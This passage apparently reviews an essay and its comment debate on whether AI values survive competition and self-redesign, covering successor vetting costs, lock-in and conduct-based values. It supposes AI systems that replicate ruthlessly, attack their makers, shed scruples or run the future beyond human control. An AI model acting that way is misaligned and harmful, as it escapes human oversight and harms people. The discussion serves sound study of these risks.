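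Interpreting the file is harder. The essay argues that preserving a component labelled "goal" wouldn't necessarily preserve what the system tries to bring about. For example, an instruction to protect forests means something different to a successor with a new idea of what counts as a forest. Some people expect advanced AI to keep its goal in a separate component, which it could leave unchanged while improving everything else, but the essay says today's systems aren't built this way.

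### How many redesigns, at what price

The essay answers the argument for decoupling mainly by saying that checking a successor takes more resources under some value systems than under others. A commenter replied that the difference will hardly matter. The commenter expected that a thousand years after AI takes off, systems would be taking stars apart for energy and could vet a successor with about a joule, roughly the energy needed to lift an apple by a metre. A successor that attacked its maker would do vastly more damage than that, so the commenter thought any sensible agent would use ten times the energy it needed and check everything twice.

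The remaining case was the early period, when vetting might still be difficult. The commenter expected only a handful of redesigns in that period. The first AI able to design a successor would have to work out most of a theory of how to pass on values, and after that, upgrades would be almost trivial. An AI that had no idea how to give a successor even roughly its own values would have little reason to build one.

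Both parts of this reply matter because the total disadvantage depends on how many checks there are and how many resources each one takes. The table shows the share of all resources a careful lineage ends up with if it starts with half and each round of vetting sets it back by a fixed percentage relative to a rival that skips vetting.

| Setback per redesign | After 5 redesigns | After 100 | After 1,000 |
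|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 49.9% | 47.5% | 27% |
| 1% | 48.7% | 27% | 0.004% |
| 10% | 37% | 0.003% | practically nothing |

With five redesigns, the careful lineage keeps more than a third of everything even if vetting causes a large setback each time. With a thousand redesigns, a setback of 1% each time almost eliminates it. If the commenter is right that the effort is needed only once, the number of redesigns doesn't matter, and a single setback of 20% leaves the careful lineage with 44%.

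The essay's author replied that vetting might never be solved, because the minds that need vetting keep changing. A superintelligence could almost certainly work out how to align a human-sized mind in five minutes, but perhaps not another superintelligence. For example, a neural network that has come to want paperclips, and now wants a better version of itself for faster hardware, may know no more about which of its connections make it want paperclips than a person knows about their own brain. The commenter conceded that different designs would need different mathematics, but doubted that each would need an entirely new theory.

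Neither of them had evidence about minds that don't yet exist. The commenter argued that an AI unable to vet a successor wouldn't build one, but this holds only for an agent that can safely wait. An agent whose rivals are upgrading may have to choose between a risky successor and falling behind. The commenter allowed for something like this, saying that if humans built several AIs at about the same time and one already cared only about replicating, it might win.

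If the commenter is right, values will soon become stable, and the ones that last will be those that happened to be in place when vetting became easy. Those values would have come from human training or a brief period of competition. If the author is right, values will keep changing for as long as new kinds of mind keep appearing, and lineages that accept almost any successor will have a lasting advantage.

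### Attempts to stop competition

A single authority could in principle end competition by force, as one version of lock-in requires. According to the essay, force would probably not end it completely, because competition could continue among the authority's own parts, and an authority that suppressed it entirely might decay. It adds that a civilisation spread over many stars would find it hard to govern settlers leaving at close to the speed of light.

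One commenter thought this underrated cooperation. The human body is made up of tens of trillions of cells that, despite an enormous number of divisions, mostly do not multiply at one another's expense. The body is a good example of what decoupling might look like. It also shows the effort involved, since cells have to restrain one another constantly and cancer still occurs.

The essay also argues from human history that the most powerful societies today are not the ones that try hardest to control what people think, though authoritarian governments put great effort into this. It infers that competition works against excessive stability in human societies, and that the same might be true for AI even with better surveillance. A commenter called the analogy contrived, because people have innate preferences that authoritarian societies satisfy badly, and many flee when they can. Such societies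 could be weak for reasons unrelated to how faithfully they pass on their values.

### Values that can't wait

Strategy-stealing works best for values that an agent can postpone acting on. An agent that wants a trillion trees can plant them in any century, but an agent that thinks lying is wrong can't lie for a thousand years and be honest afterwards, because it objects to every lie. An agent that wants all its successors to live well has the same problem. If competition rewards overworking its copies, the agent must either accept a disadvantage or give up what it values for as long as the competition lasts.

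The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked in a 2025 talk whether goodness can compete. The answer depends partly on how much of what people call goodness concerns outcomes, which an agent can pursue later, and how much concerns conduct. An agent that waits until the competition is over to pursue the outcomes it values might still value them by then, but competition could have steadily removed all its scruples about how to achieve them.

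Honest conduct can also be an advantage. An agent that never breaks agreements may find more partners, and rivals then have to imitate its honesty to keep up. Beren Millidge's keynote gives some support to this idea by tracing human values to Malthusian competition. If scarcity produced human fairness and friendship, further competition could produce values in machines that people would recognise. AI systems would still converge on values that help them compete, but those values would be kinder than Hendrycks expects. This would probably require agents that meet repeatedly and can hurt one another, as people can. An AI system with nothing to gain or fear from humans could be fair to other AI systems but indifferent to people.

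The essay's own position is in between. It argues that competition wouldn't necessarily drive every agent towards one best set of values, because an agent's environment consists mostly of other agents, and many different combinations of strategies can be stable. Animals have competed for hundreds of millions of years and still carry peculiar traits inherited from distant ancestors. So the initial values could influence those that exist much later, even if nobody could predict which would survive.

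If this is right, a plan to make AI safe by building one that competes as hard as any rival, redesigns itself as often as necessary, and still serves human values would fail, because under continuing competition, agents whose values change more easily would outgrow it. The same pressure works against an AI that is fanatical about paperclips, since it would have to vet its successors just as strictly. The essay estimates that a future run by AI systems with such shifting values would be about a tenth as good, in expectation, as one that humans controlled, but better than one full of paperclips. It therefore suggests trying to build successors that people would be glad to see flourish on their own terms, and delaying advanced AI to allow more time for this.
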